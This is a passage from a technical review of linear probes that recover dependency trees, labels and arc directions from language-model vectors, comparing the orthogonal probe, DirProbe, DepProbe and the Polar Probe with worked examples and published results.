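The orthogonal probe is harder to train. A reviewer of the paper pointed out that its loss is not convex, so training can settle on a suboptimal solution. The 2019 probe's loss is also not convex in $B$, the matrix that training adjusts, although Limisiewicz and Mareček contrast the two probes on this point. With one-dimensional vectors and a target of 1, for instance, $|1-b^2|$ has separate minima at 1 and −1. The 2019 loss is convex in $B^TB$, because the predicted distances are linear in that matrix. Limisiewicz and Mareček also had to limit the size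 of the orthogonal probe's training steps to prevent sudden jumps in the loss, mainly in depth probes.

The orthogonal probe also needs more memory, because $V$ must be square to be orthogonal and so cannot start with a low rank. For word vectors of 4,096 numbers, $V$ has 16.8 million entries, compared with 1.05 million for a 2019 probe of rank 256. The difference hardly matters on BERT, where the joint probe for all eight tasks stores 1,056,768 numbers, barely more than one full-rank 2019 probe. Training it took about 35 minutes on a single graphics card.

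Joint training also lowers UUAS, from 82.47% with syntactic distance alone to 80.86% with depth added and 79.03% with all eight tasks. Adding depth does allow the probe to produce directed trees. There is therefore no reason to prefer the orthogonal probe for recovering the tree alone, and joint training is worth the lower scores only for comparing tasks.

Experiments on newer models support this. In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) trained orthogonal and 2019 probes on 32 open models with up to 8 billion parameters, using only the syntactic distance task. The two probes' scores were correlated across the models, and Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the orthogonal probe's extra dimensions are not critical. Because of limited computing resources, they trained only one orthogonal probe per model, on the layer where the 2019 probe worked best. Neither probe's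 UUAS predicted how often a model preferred grammatical sentences to ungrammatical ones across a large set of English constructions.

### Later uses

*Examining Cross-lingual Contextual Embeddings with Orthogonal Structural Probes* (Limisiewicz and Mareček, 2021) is the most direct extension of the orthogonal probe. It gave each of nine languages its own rotation of multilingual BERT's vectors, but used the same scaling vector across languages for each task. The correlation for syntactic distance was, on average, the same as with a separate probe for each language. When the languages also shared the rotation, the correlation fell by 0.015 on average. It did not fall for English or Finnish, but fell by 0.039 for Chinese and 0.032 for Basque. The drop was generally smaller for languages more similar to English.

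Limisiewicz and Mareček take the first result as a sign that the languages' vector spaces have the same shape and differ only by a rotation. The test is not very demanding, because each rotation has 294,528 degrees of freedom, while the four scaling vectors that the languages share contain 3,072 numbers in total. The result with a fully shared rotation is more informative, because the same directions must then work for every language.

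Learning a separate rotation also requires annotated sentences in that language. Without any, the probes with separate rotations identified the correct head for 34 to 41% of words in five test languages, compared with 53 to 71% for the fully shared probe. Limisiewicz and Mareček estimate that learning a rotation takes 100 to 1,000 sentences.

A year later, Limisiewicz and Mareček (2022) used the method to change a model's behaviour. In *Don't Forget About Pronouns*, they wanted to remove gender stereotypes from BERT and a related model, ELECTRA, without removing real information about gender. A model may expect "she" after "nurse" because of a stereotype, but if the sentence has already called the nurse "he", the model should keep that information. They trained one rotation with two scaling vectors, one for the stereotypes attached to nouns and one for the gender that pronouns indicate. Stereotypes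 took up 18 to 80 dimensions, depending on the model.

They then removed those dimensions from the last layer of the smaller BERT. A measure of how strongly 104 professions shifted the model's choice between "he" and "she" fell from 0.504 to 0.136. When they kept the dimensions that mattered more for factual gender, the measure fell only to 0.184, but words such as "king" retained more of their influence on the pronoun. In both cases, the model's accuracy at guessing hidden words dropped from 52.6% to 47.9%. The experiment shows that the selected dimensions affect the model's predictions. Limisiewicz and Mareček did not remove the syntax dimensions and test BERT's output, so the overlap counts do not show whether those dimensions affect its predictions too.

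*AST-Probe* (2022) applies a related idea to the syntax trees of code rather than dependency trees. Its probe learns an orthogonal projection onto a syntactic subspace, then reconstructs the full tree from that subspace.

Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, asked whether a rotation can separate syntax from meaning in GPT-2 and Pythia models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. Their method uses one vector per sentence and no trees. It learns two sets of dimensions, one in which paraphrases are close together and one in which sentences with the same grammatical template but different words are. They then looked up the nearest neighbours of new sentences in each set. On a scale where 0 means that both sets find matching templates equally well and 1 means that only the syntax set finds them, the rotation scored 0.85, compared with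 0.33 for dividing up the model's original coordinates. For paraphrases, the corresponding figures were 0.67 and 0.16.

Saha and colleagues also tried a more general linear map that does not require perpendicular directions. It scored 0.94 for templates and 0.66 for paraphrases, so a rotation was enough for most of the separation. This agrees with the BERT results, in which the shared rotation reduced accuracy only slightly and a scaling vector without a rotation did badly. But the two experiments test different things. Saha and colleagues assign separate dimensions to syntax and meaning in advance and measure how well each set captures what it was assigned, whereas Limisiewicz and Mareček let the tasks share dimensions and found that syntax and meaning did not. The paraphrases also often share many words with the original sentences, which makes them easier to find without any grasp of meaning.

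## Recovering directed and labeled arcs with separate matrices

For "The dog chased a cat", a perfect distance probe returns the four correct links but does not identify "dog" rather than "cat" as the subject. To form a dependency tree, each link also needs a direction, from head to dependent, and a label.

Directing the arcs of an undirected tree only requires choosing a root, because every arc must then point away from it. A tree over five words therefore has five possible orientations, one for each root. DirProbe recovers the directions, and DepProbe also recovers the labels. Each adds a second matrix to the distance matrix $B$.

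### DirProbe takes direction from depth

Kulmizev and colleagues trained the 2019 distance and depth probes separately and combined their predictions afterwards:

1. The word with the smallest predicted depth becomes the root.
2. For each pair of words, the arc from the shallower word to the deeper one gets a score of minus the predicted distance. The opposite arc gets a score of $-\infty$, which rules it out.
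3. The Chu-Liu-Edmonds algorithm finds the directed tree with the highest total score.

Chu-Liu-Edmonds first gives each word its best-scoring head and then removes any cycles. DirProbe permits only arcs that lead to a deeper word, so cycles cannot form. It therefore assigns each word the nearest shallower word as its head.

The next table applies the rule to the invented distances from the spanning-tree example, with invented depths.

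| Word | Predicted depth | Distance to each shallower word | Head |
|---|---|---|---|
| chased | 0.1 | none | root |
| dog | 0.9 | chased 1.3 | chased |
| cat | 1.1 | chased 1.4, dog 1.9 | chased |
| The | 1.8 | dog 0.8, chased 2.2, cat 3.3 | dog |
| a | 2.2 | cat 0.9, chased 1.7, dog 2.8, The 3.7 | cat |

The depths can also correct the links. When the predicted distance between "chased" and "a" fell to 1.2, the minimum spanning tree became a chain in which "cat" was attached to "a". DirProbe still finds the right tree, because "a" is deeper than "cat" and cannot be its head. But a wrong depth can also introduce an error when the distances alone give the correct links. With the distances in the table but a depth of 1.0 for "a", slightly shallower than "cat", DirProbe attaches "a" to "chased" and "cat" to "a".

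Kulmizev and colleagues tested the probe on ELMo and multilingual BERT in 13 languages. With BERT, UAS reached about 79% in the best languages, but only 52% in Turkish and 51% in Chinese. ELMo's best result was 65%. Layers 7 and 8 were BERT's best individual layers, but a trained weighted average of all layers generally did better. Turkish had the smallest treebank, with 3,664 sentences, but cutting every other treebank to that size changed the results very little overall.

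They also anticipated the objection that a probe trained on both distances and depths is too expressive. They replied that the two matrices capture different properties of the tree and that neither is trained to maximize UAS. This is fair as far as training goes, but a DirProbe score reflects two linear maps, so one cannot compare it directly with the UUAS of a distance probe and credit the difference to direction.

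### DepProbe replaces depth with labels

Müller-Eberstein and colleagues kept the distance matrix and replaced the depth matrix with a label classifier. The distance between two words and the loss for a sentence of $n$ words are

$$d_B(h_i,h_j)=\lVert B(h_i-h_j)\rVert,\qquad \mathcal L_B=\frac1{n^2}\sum_{i,j}\big|d_T(w_i,w_j)-d_B(h_i,h_j)\big|.$$

Unlike the 2019 loss, this one fits unsquared distances, which may reduce accuracy because they cannot match every tree exactly.

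The label matrix $L$ has one row for each of the 37 relations in Universal Dependencies, with "root" counted as a relation. Multiplying a word vector by $L$ gives one score per label, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p(k\mid h_i)=\frac{\exp\big((Lh_i)_k\big)}{\sum_m \exp\big((Lh_i)_m\big)},\qquad \mathcal L_L=-\frac1n\sum_i \ln p(r_i\mid h_i).$$

Here $r_i$ is the correct label of word $i$. The loss is zero if every correct label has a probability of 1, and it grows as those probabilities fall. Invented probabilities for the example, with only four labels, might be:

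| Word | root | nsubj | obj | det |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.01 | **0.97** |
| dog | 0.03 | **0.80** | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| chased | **0.90** | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| a | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.02 | **0.97** |
| cat | 0.06 | 0.28 | **0.64** | 0.02 |

The loss is 0.17, and more than half of it comes from "cat", whose correct label has a probability of only 0.64.

Training minimizes the sum $\mathcal L_B+\mathcal L_L$. The two matrices share no parameters, and in the experiments they take input from different layers of the language model. Apart from the shared training schedule, DepProbe consists of two independent probes, and it combines their outputs only when it builds the tree.

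### Building the tree

DepProbe decodes a sentence as follows:

1. Make the word with the highest probability of being the root the first word of the tree.
2. Find the shortest distance between a word inside the tree and a word outside it. The outside word becomes a dependent of the inside word.
3. Give the new word its most probable label other than "root".
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until every word is in the tree.

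With the distances and probabilities above, the algorithm recovers the correct tree:

| Step | Word added | Head | Distance | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | chased | none | – | root |
| 2 | dog | chased | 1.3 | nsubj |
| 3 | The | dog | 0.8 | det |
| 4 | cat | chased | 1.4 | obj |
| 5 | a | cat | 0.9 | det |

(The distances here are squared, as in the earlier example. Taking square roots would not change any step.)

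Now suppose that the classifier had given "dog" a root probability of 0.95 and everything else had stayed the same:

| Step | Word added | Head | Distance | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | dog | none | – | root |
| 2 | The | dog | 0.8 | det |
| 3 | chased | dog | 1.3 | obj |
| 4 | cat | chased | 1.4 | obj |
| 5 | a | cat | 0.9 | det |

The arc between "dog" and "chased" has flipped, so "chased" now depends on "dog". It gets the label obj because 0.05 is the highest of its remaining probabilities. The other three arcs are unchanged. UUAS is still 4 out of 4, but UAS and LAS are both 3 out of 5.

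Steps 2 to 4 are Prim's algorithm, which finds the same minimum spanning tree from any starting word, so the choice of root affects only the arcs' directions and labels. A wrong root flips only the arcs on the path between it and the true root, and gives every word on that path the wrong head. If the classifier had chosen "a", it would have flipped two arcs and given three words the wrong head. A wrong root in a distant subordinate clause causes more errors than one next to the main verb.

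The main difference from DirProbe is that DepProbe cannot correct a bad link. DirProbe has a depth for every word and can use these depths to reject a link that the distances support.

### Results on 13 treebanks

Müller-Eberstein and colleagues used multilingual BERT and one treebank for each of the 13 languages in the DirProbe study. They chose the layers using English development data, where layer 6 was best for distances (78% UUAS) and layer 7 for labels (86% correct). They included punctuation in both training and testing, which earlier probing studies did not, so their scores are not directly comparable with earlier scores.

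They compared DepProbe with their own rank-128 version of DirProbe and with a neural parser that scores every possible head for each word. Training the parser also adjusts multilingual BERT. The table gives averages over the treebanks, each based on three training runs. In the last two columns, the training and test languages differ.

| | Trained parameters | UAS, same language | LAS, same language | UAS, other language | LAS, other language |
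|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned parser | 183 million | 91% | 88% | 52% | 35% |
| DirProbe | 197,000 | about 70% | – | about 36% | – |
| DepProbe | 127,000 | 67% | 60% | about 38% | about 22% |

Within a language, DirProbe finds about 3 percentage points more heads than DepProbe. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues attribute this to DirProbe's more complex decoder. But that decoder is equivalent to choosing the nearest shallower word, so the advantage more likely comes from the depths, which provide a second source of evidence about each link. Across languages, DepProbe is about 2 points ahead and its scores vary less.

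DepProbe is smaller partly because of the settings used. Its label matrix has 37 rows, while the depth matrix in this version of DirProbe has 128. A depth probe can work with far fewer, since a single dimension was almost enough in the orthogonal probe. Replacing Chu-Liu-Edmonds with the simple rule also removes the claimed difference in decoding speed, where running time grows with the square of sentence length for DepProbe and up to the cube for DirProbe. Training took about 15 minutes for DepProbe, 20 for DirProbe and two hours for the parser.

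Most of the 28-point LAS gap between DepProbe and the parser seems to come from fine-tuning, which changed the parser's vectors, and only a few points from the restriction to linear maps. *Sort by Structure* (Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and Plank, 2022) trained the same type of parser on frozen vectors from multilingual BERT and reached 74% LAS in English and an average of 63% over nine treebanks. *Multilingual Nonce Dependency Treebanks* (Arps, Kallmeyer and colleagues, 2023) measured 68% for DepProbe in English. The conditions of these experiments differ somewhat, so the comparison is approximate.

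### Which arcs and labels go wrong

DepProbe labels function words about as well as the parser does. Determiners, auxiliaries, prepositions and conjunctions come from small sets of words that have similar vectors wherever they occur. This affects accuracy on the copula, which is 85% in English, where the label almost always belongs to a form of "be", and 65% in Japanese, where more words can have the label and many of them also occur with other labels.

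The probe also captures adjectival modifiers, adverbs and subjects fairly well, and objects to a lesser degree. A noun can be either a subject or an object, so its vector must contain some information about its role in the sentence as well as its part of speech. The parser outperforms the probe by a wider margin on clauses that serve as subjects or complements, whose main words vary more and are often further from their heads. The margin is also wider for rare relations, such as the link between a slip of the tongue and its correction.

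The parser identifies the root label 14 percentage points more accurately than DepProbe. Misidentifying the root does more harm than other errors because it also changes the direction of arcs. Both systems tend to confuse root nouns with subjects or noun modifiers. Verbs make up 70% of roots, and DepProbe confuses these root verbs with the main verbs of certain subordinate or loosely attached clauses about twice as often as the parser does.

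Across all the treebanks combined, DepProbe finds the exact head of 69.7% of words, and the parser finds 92.1%. Both do badly on very long arcs, but these are rare. The median arc spans 2 words, and only 6.7% of arcs span more than 10. Much of the difference in accuracy therefore comes from cases where DepProbe picks a word within five places of the right head.

This weakness persists with newer models. When Diego-Simón and colleagues trained a classifier to predict which arcs the Polar Probe would detect, arc length and depth were better predictors than how improbable the words were under a language model.

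### Choosing a treebank or a model

Müller-Eberstein and colleagues built DepProbe partly to help choose which language to train a parser on when the target language has no annotated sentences. The choice matters a great deal. On Japanese, the fine-tuned parser reached 93% LAS after training on Japanese and 8% after training on Arabic. Testing every candidate language with a full parser takes a lot of compute, so they asked whether the probe, which needs much less, would rank the candidates in the same order.

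The paper's abstract states that DepProbe identifies the best source treebank 94% of the time. The underlying result concerns pairs: given two candidates, the one with the higher DepProbe score also gives the better parser 94% of the time. The figure comes from a rank correlation $\tau_w$ of 0.88, converted by

$$\frac{\tau_w+1}{2}=\frac{0.88+1}{2}=0.94.$$

Picking the single best of a dozen candidates is harder than this. The correlation also covers 169 (13 × 13) combinations of source and target, so it must include the 13 where both are the same treebank. Those are easy to rank near the top, and $\tau_w$ gives the top ranks extra weight. A baseline that only compares the languages' grammatical features, without any probe, has a $\tau_w$ of 0.72, or 86%. DepProbe is clearly better, but the improvement is more modest than the 94% alone suggests.

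Labels seem partly responsible for this. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues compared the matrices of different languages by the angles between their subspaces. Across languages, the similarity of the label matrices had a correlation of 0.73 with the parser's LAS, compared with 0.68 for the distance matrices and 0.62 for DirProbe's depth matrices. Depth may be represented less consistently across languages, which would also explain why DirProbe loses its lead when the language changes.

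*Sort by Structure* used DepProbe to choose between language models instead. Across 46 combinations of model and language, the model with the higher probe score gave the better parser in 79% of pairs. UUAS from the undirected distances alone predicted the better parser almost exactly as well, so the labels added little.

RemBERT accounted for many of the errors. After fine-tuning, it gave the best parser in four of nine languages, yet the probe consistently ranked it low. Without RemBERT, the figure rose to 89%. A nonlinear parser on RemBERT's frozen vectors also did poorly, with 56% LAS in English against 74% for multilingual BERT, so the probe's linearity does not explain the low rankings. A low DepProbe score is evidence about a model's frozen vectors, but it does not reliably predict what the model can learn with further training.

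### In what sense the result is linear

Both of DepProbe's maps are linear. DepProbe gives each word the label with the highest of 37 linear scores, and the softmax does not change which label that is. The softmax can affect the choice of root, however, because DepProbe compares root probabilities between words. With only two labels, root and nsubj, a word with scores of 5 and 6 has a root probability of 0.27, while a word with scores of 3 and 0 has one of 0.95. The second word becomes the root despite its lower root score. This is a minor departure from linearity, and the softmax has no trained parameters.

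Each word has exactly one incoming arc, so the arc's label can be stored with the dependent without losing information. DepProbe's label classifier uses only the dependent's vector, and it gives the same answer whatever the head is. Its label score therefore shows that a word's role can be read linearly from the word's own vector. The Polar Probe tests whether the pair of vectors encodes the relation between the two words, which DepProbe's label score does not show.

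The scores reflect this independence. For multilingual BERT in English, Arps and colleagues report correct labels for 87.1% of words, correct heads for 74.2%, and both for 67.9%. DepProbe therefore attaches about 26% of words to the wrong head, but roughly three quarters of those still get the right label.

A label accuracy of 87% is less impressive than it sounds, because some labels do not require context. A word such as "the" is a determiner nearly everywhere. When Arps and colleagues trained DepProbe on multilingual BERT's input embeddings, which are the same for a word piece in every sentence, it labeled 65% to 75% of words correctly in five languages but found the right head for only 43% to 50%.

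Arps and colleagues also tested the probe on grammatical nonsense. They replaced nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with other real words that had appeared elsewhere in the same syntactic context. For multilingual BERT in English, LAS fell by 4.1 points, much less than the drop Hall Maudslay and Cotterell found with invented words, although the probes and scores differ. In all five languages, accuracy fell more for heads than for labels, which is expected if many labels depend mainly on the word itself.

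### Models that read from left to right

Predicting the label from a single vector is a particular limitation with models such as GPT-2, in which each word's vector depends only on that word and those before it. The vector for "dog" is therefore identical in "The dog barked" and "The dog food smelled", although the correct label is nsubj in the first sentence and compound in the second. DepProbe has to give the same label in both, so it will be wrong in at least one. A probe that also used the vector of "barked" or "food" could distinguish the two cases.

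mGPT is a multilingual model that reads from left to right. BERT and RoBERTa read in both directions and do not have this problem. Arps and colleagues obtained the following results with DepProbe in English.

| Model | Reads | Label correct | UAS | LAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual BERT | both directions | 87.1% | 74.2% | 67.9% |
| RoBERTa | both directions | 85.9% | 70.9% | 64.0% |
| mGPT | left to right | 82.8% | 58.9% | 52.2% |
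| GPT-2 | left to right | 82.4% | 53.1% | 47.1% |

Accuracy drops much more for heads than for labels, which suggests that the missing context also affects the distances and the choice of root. The models also differ in size and training data, so reading direction is not the only possible cause. In Russian, mGPT scored slightly higher than multilingual BERT, perhaps because its training data emphasized Russian. Still, most current large language models read from left to right, so a low LAS from DepProbe is not evidence that such a model encodes little syntax.

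### What researchers use instead

The study by Arps and colleagues appears to be the latest published use of DepProbe. More recent work has recovered arc directions or labels with other methods.

Agarwal and colleagues avoided the single root decision with their "head word probe". It has one matrix and is trained to pick each word's head from all the other words and an artificial root, using the distances between transformed vectors, so a mistake about one word need not flip a whole path of arcs. But distance is symmetric, so direction has to come from the lengths of the arcs. If the nearest word counts as the head, "dog" must be closer to "chased" than to "The", and "chased" must be closer to the artificial root than to "dog". The probe picks each word's head separately, so it can also make two words each other's heads, and the result is then not a tree. On the test sentences, its UAS was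 generally higher than the UUAS of the 2019 and orthogonal probes, so it evidently learned direction, but it does not produce labels.

A study of how well models represent particular relations may not need predicted labels. Vigneaux and colleagues scored each relation separately using an undirected probe and the annotated labels, without a label matrix. Such scores cannot show whether the vectors distinguish a subject from an object.

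Two other recent methods do not use linear maps of the word vectors. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Parameter-Free Bayesian Framework for Probing Labeled Dependency Trees*, extract labeled trees from a model's attention scores without training an additional network. Matsuda and Asahara (2026), in *Probing the Dynamics of Syntactic Ability Acquisition Throughout LLM Pretraining*, fine-tuned small add-on matrices inside OLMo-2, an open language model, to make it write out a sentence's parse as a table. They repeated this for 33 languages at 24 stages of the model's training. Because the fine-tuning changes how the model processes the sentence, the scores measure how easily the model learns to parse, not whether a linear map could read the tree from the original vectors.

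## Reading labels and direction from angles

The Polar Probe recovers links, labels and directions with one matrix. It uses the distance between two words to determine whether they are linked, as the 2019 probe does, and the angle of the line between them to determine the link's label and direction. In 2024, Diego-Simón and colleagues recovered 70.2% of the labeled, directed arcs in English web text from BERT-large this way. However, the probe's distance and angle losses conflict on many ordinary sentences, and its label score combines the two words more simply than the geometry suggests.

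### One matrix and two losses

For a dependent and its head, call the difference $s = B(h_{\text{head}} - h_{\text{dep}})$ the arc vector. The 2019 distance probe is trained to give every arc vector a squared length of 1, but it has no target for the vector's direction. *Finding Universal Grammatical Relations in Multilingual BERT* plotted arc vectors from such a probe for 11 languages. They formed clusters that largely agreed with the Universal Dependencies labels, even though the probe was trained without labels. Subjects and objects fell into separate clusters. Some groupings were finer than the annotation. Adjectives before the noun were separate from those after it, and determiners split into definite articles, indefinite articles, possessives and demonstratives.

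The Polar Probe makes these directions part of the training target. It adds an angular loss to the 2019 distance loss:

$$\mathcal L_A = \operatorname*{mean}_{a,b}\big(\cos(s_a,s_b) - t_{ab}\big)^2,\qquad t_{ab}=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if arcs } a \text{ and } b \text{ have the same label}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

A cosine of 1 means two arc vectors point the same way, and a cosine of 0 means they are perpendicular. The distance loss covers all pairs of words within a sentence. The angular loss covers only linked words, but it compares arcs from different sentences, so every subject arc in the corpus should point the same way. This requires all arc vectors to run from dependent to head, which Diego-Simón and colleagues built into the formula in 2025 by giving each arc a sign of 1 or −1. Training minimizes $\mathcal L_S + 10\,\mathcal L_A$, where $\mathcal L_S$ is the distance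 loss and $\mathcal L_A$ is the angular loss.

After training, the arc vectors with a given label are averaged to form that label's prototype. To parse a new sentence, the probe finds the minimum spanning tree and compares each link in it with every prototype. The link gets the label whose prototype has the largest absolute cosine with it, and the sign of that cosine gives the link's direction.

### Labeling an arc by hand

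Suppose that the probe has only three dimensions and that the prototypes for nsubj, obj and det lie exactly along the three axes. Invented positions for three words of "The dog chased a cat" are:

| Word | nsubj axis | obj axis | det axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| chased | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| dog | −0.7 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| cat | 0.3 | −0.5 | −0.4 |

Subtracting "dog" from "chased" gives $(1.1, 0.3, 0)$. Its squared length is $1.21 + 0.09 = 1.3$, the same as in the spanning-tree example, so its length is 1.14. The cosines with the three prototypes are $1.1/1.14 = 0.96$ for nsubj, 0.26 for obj and 0 for det, so the label is nsubj. Because the nsubj cosine is positive, the head is "chased", the word we subtracted from.

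The order of subtraction does not matter. "Dog" minus "chased" has a cosine of −0.96 with nsubj, which is still the largest in absolute value. The minus sign means that the second word, "chased", is again the head. For "chased" minus "cat", the cosines are 0.09, 0.85 and 0.51, so the label is obj.

The probe chooses the direction of each link separately. The four links in this sentence have 16 possible combinations of directions, but only five form a tree. The method doesn't rule out the other 11, in which some word has two heads. But a wrong sign reverses only one arc, whereas a wrong root in DepProbe reverses a whole path.

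### Results on English web text

Diego-Simón and colleagues used the English Web Treebank, which contains blogs, newsgroup posts, emails and reviews. They trained on 11,827 sentences and tested on 1,869. All three models did best at layer 16.

| Model | Parameters | Reads | LAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 340 million | both directions | 70.2% |
| Llama-2-7B | 7 billion | left to right | 62.9% |
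| Mistral-7B | 7 billion | left to right | 60.6% |

The smallest and oldest model did best, which fits DepProbe's results, since DepProbe also did better on models that read in both directions. According to the paper, the Polar Probe matches DepProbe's accuracy, but the comparison is rough because DepProbe's published scores come from other models and use a LAS that includes the root.

A separate test used the annotated arcs to measure labels alone. Its score, the AUC, is the probability that a pair of arcs with the same label has a higher cosine than a pair with different labels, so guessing scores 50%.

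| Vectors | Label AUC |
|---|---|
| Polar Probe | 95% |
| Raw vectors, no probe | 80% |
| 2019 linear probe | 74% |
| Polar Probe trained on a randomly initialized model | 50% |

The raw vectors do well, probably because words of the same part of speech lie close together. Lines from determiners to nouns then tend to point in one direction and lines from nouns to verbs in another. More surprisingly, the linear probe scores lower, which may be due to its training target. Coenen and colleagues showed that in an exact squared-distance tree, all arcs of a sentence are perpendicular to each other, including arcs with the same label.

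The random model shows that the probe cannot produce labels on its own, but it is an easy baseline to beat. Context-free input embeddings would be a stricter test, since DepProbe labeled most words correctly from them.

The 95% is also an average over labels, and one direction may suit some labels better than others. Vigneaux and colleagues conjecture that relations with diverse heads are hard to recover because attention has to point in independent or even conflicting directions. A probe with a single prototype per label might well have the same problem.

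According to the paper's abstract, the Polar Probe outperforms the linear probe nearly twofold. On Llama-2-7B, the Polar Probe's LAS was about 90% higher, which implies a LAS of roughly 33% for the linear probe at layer 16. But the linear probe was trained without labels. Diego-Simón and colleagues obtained its labels by computing prototypes from its arc vectors. The comparison therefore shows the benefit of training on labels, not of using angles. Isolating the benefit of angles would require a comparison with a probe that has separate matrices for distances and labels, trained on the same vectors. The paper defines an "Angular Probe", trained on the angular loss alone, but does not include it among the baselines.

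UUAS was the same as for the linear probe, so adding labels neither helped nor harmed the recovery of links. The best rank was 128, close to the 64 or 128 of the 2019 experiments. The rank must be at least 36 for the prototypes of the 36 relations other than "root" to be perpendicular.

Diego-Simón and colleagues tested whether the code stays the same under nesting. They built 100 sentences such as "The book that the boy besides the car reads fascinates my teacher" and compared them with two shorter versions, "The book fascinates my teacher" and the same sentence with only "that the boy reads" inserted. In a plot of the main directions of variation, the words of the main clause were in almost the same places in all three. This suggests that a relation has the same direction whatever surrounds it, although the evidence comes from one sentence pattern.

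### What each word contributes to the label

The cosine between a link and a prototype $p_c$ is a dot product divided by two lengths. The dot product splits into two parts:

$$p_c\cdot B(h_i-h_j) = (B^Tp_c)\cdot h_i - (B^Tp_c)\cdot h_j.$$

Each part is a linear score for a single word. In the example above, the nsubj scores are 0.4 for "chased" and −0.7 for "dog", and the difference is 1.1. The length of the link is the same for every label, so dividing by it does not affect the choice of label. The probe thus gives each word one score per label. It chooses the label for which the two words' scores differ most, after adjusting for the prototypes' lengths, and makes the word with the higher score the head.

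Roller and Erk (2016), in *Relations such as Hypernymy*, discuss the same property in classifiers that decide whether one word is a more general term for another, as "animal" is for "cat". A linear classifier that receives the difference between two word vectors, or the two vectors side by side, only adds a score for each word, with no term for how the words interact. So it may accept "animal" as a general term for "sofa" just because "animal" looks like a general term. Similarly, a syntactic probe could label a link det just because one of its words is "the".

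Roller and Erk's vectors were the same in every sentence, whereas BERT's vector for "dog" can already contain the information that the dog is doing the chasing. A correct label from BERT's vectors is therefore evidence that BERT has combined the words, because the probe cannot combine them itself.

Subjects and objects illustrate this well. Subtract each word's obj score from its nsubj score:

| Word | nsubj score minus obj score |
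|---|---|
| dog | −0.9 |
| chased | −0.1 |
| cat | 0.8 |

If the prototypes have equal length and the cosines are positive, the probe chooses nsubj over obj when the verb is above the noun on this combined scale, and obj when it is below. The subject and object are compared with the same verb, so the verb only sets a threshold, and whatever distinguishes the two nouns must be in their own vectors. DepProbe relies on the same kind of information.

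The head's vector does help in other cases. In a left-to-right model, DepProbe has to give "dog" the same label in "The dog barked" and "The dog food smelled", but the Polar Probe can give it different labels because "barked" and "food" have different scores.

### Where distance and angle conflict

If both losses were zero, every arc vector would have length 1 and equal the prototype of its label. A dependent's position would then be its head's position minus that prototype.

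In "big red car", both adjectives depend on "car" and have the label amod. Both would therefore lie at the same point, the position of "car" minus the amod prototype. Their predicted distance would be 0, but their tree distance is 2. The spanning tree would link "big" to "red" first and then attach only one of them to "car", so one of the two links would be wrong.

Chains of dependencies with the same label cause the opposite error. In "The mouse by the cat beside the fox moves", one of the test sentences from 2025, "cat" depends on "mouse" and "fox" depends on "cat", both with the label nmod. The path from "fox" to "mouse" is two identical steps in a straight line, so its length is 2 and the squared distance is 4 instead of 2.

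| Path between the two words | Tree distance | Squared distance with ideal angles |
|---|---|---|
| Two arcs with different labels | 2 | 2 |
| Two arcs with the same label and the same head ("big", "red") | 2 | 0 |
| Two arcs with the same label in a chain ("mouse", "fox") | 2 | 4 |
| Determiners of two linked nouns ("The" mouse, "the" cat) | 3 | 1 |

There is a simple rule behind the table. For each label $c$, let $n_c$ be the number of arcs on the path that go up the tree minus the number that go down. The squared distance is then

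$$\sum_c n_c^2.$$

This equals the tree distance whenever no label occurs twice on the path. That condition fails even in "The dog chased a cat", where the two det arcs on the path from "The" to "a" cancel, leaving a squared distance of 2 instead of 4.

That error doesn't change the tree, because the four truly linked pairs are still closer together than any other pair. The chain error doesn't change it either, since it only pushes unlinked words further apart. The cases in the second and fourth rows can produce wrong links. The two determiners in "the mouse by the cat" are exactly as close as linked words, so the algorithm may link them. Words in a list pose the same problem as "big" and "red". In "apples, pears and plums", for example, both "pears" and "plums" depend on "apples" with the label conj.

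The losses conflict, but the parses can still be correct. Suppose the arc vectors of "big" and "red" both have length 1 but differ in direction by an angle $\theta$. The squared distance between the adjectives is then $2 - 2\cos\theta$. At any angle above 60 degrees, it is greater than 1 and the spanning tree is correct. At 90 degrees, it is exactly 2, and the amod prototype can still lie midway between the two vectors, at 45 degrees to each, with a cosine of 0.71. If every other prototype has a smaller cosine with each vector, both arcs get the right label.

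So a probe can have both perfect distances and correct labels, but only with an angular loss above zero. The margin for error shrinks as more arcs in the sentence share a label. For $m$ perpendicular unit vectors, the squared cosines with any one direction sum to at most 1. Four arcs with the same label can therefore have an average squared cosine of at most ¼ with their prototype, or a typical cosine of at most 0.5.

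Real probes are far from the ideal in any case. On BERT-large, Coenen and colleagues found that an arc's average squared length under the 2019 probe ranged from about 1.2 to 2.5, depending on its label. The Polar Probe's unchanged UUAS suggests that its compromise does little harm overall. Measuring its accuracy on dependents that share both a head and a label would test this more directly.

Separate matrices would avoid the conflict. "Big" and "red" could then lie at the same point in the label space but stay apart in the distance space. But this would give up the Polar Probe's most distinctive claim, that a single subspace holds the whole labeled tree.

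Another solution is to allow a more flexible relation between the two words. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (Wattenberg and Viégas, 2024) describes a scheme in which each relation has a matrix $A$ and a vector $b$, and holds between two vectors $x$ and $y$ if $x \approx Ay + b$. In the Polar Probe's space, $x$ is the head, $y$ is the dependent, $b$ is the prototype, and $A$ leaves $y$ unchanged. If $A$ instead discarded some dimensions of $y$, several dependents at different positions could fit the same head.

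### From syntax to meaning

Diego-Simón, Orhan and colleagues (2026), in *Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs*, tested whether models use the same code for facts stated in a text. They generated short descriptions in five domains:

| Domain | Typical statement |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic order | x is greater than z |
| Layouts | the ball is left of the plane |
| Social roles | the pilot follows the teacher |
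| Family trees | Amelia is the mother of James |
| Metro maps | the mall is one stop after the lake on line A |

Each description defines a graph, with entities in place of words and relations in place of arcs. The statements come in random order. Related entities tend to appear close together, so a probe might succeed by using word position. To prevent this, each text ends with a list of all its entities in a fixed order, and the probe uses only the vectors from that list. For each domain, a probe was trained on 30 graphs, each described in 20 ways, and tested on 50 new ones.

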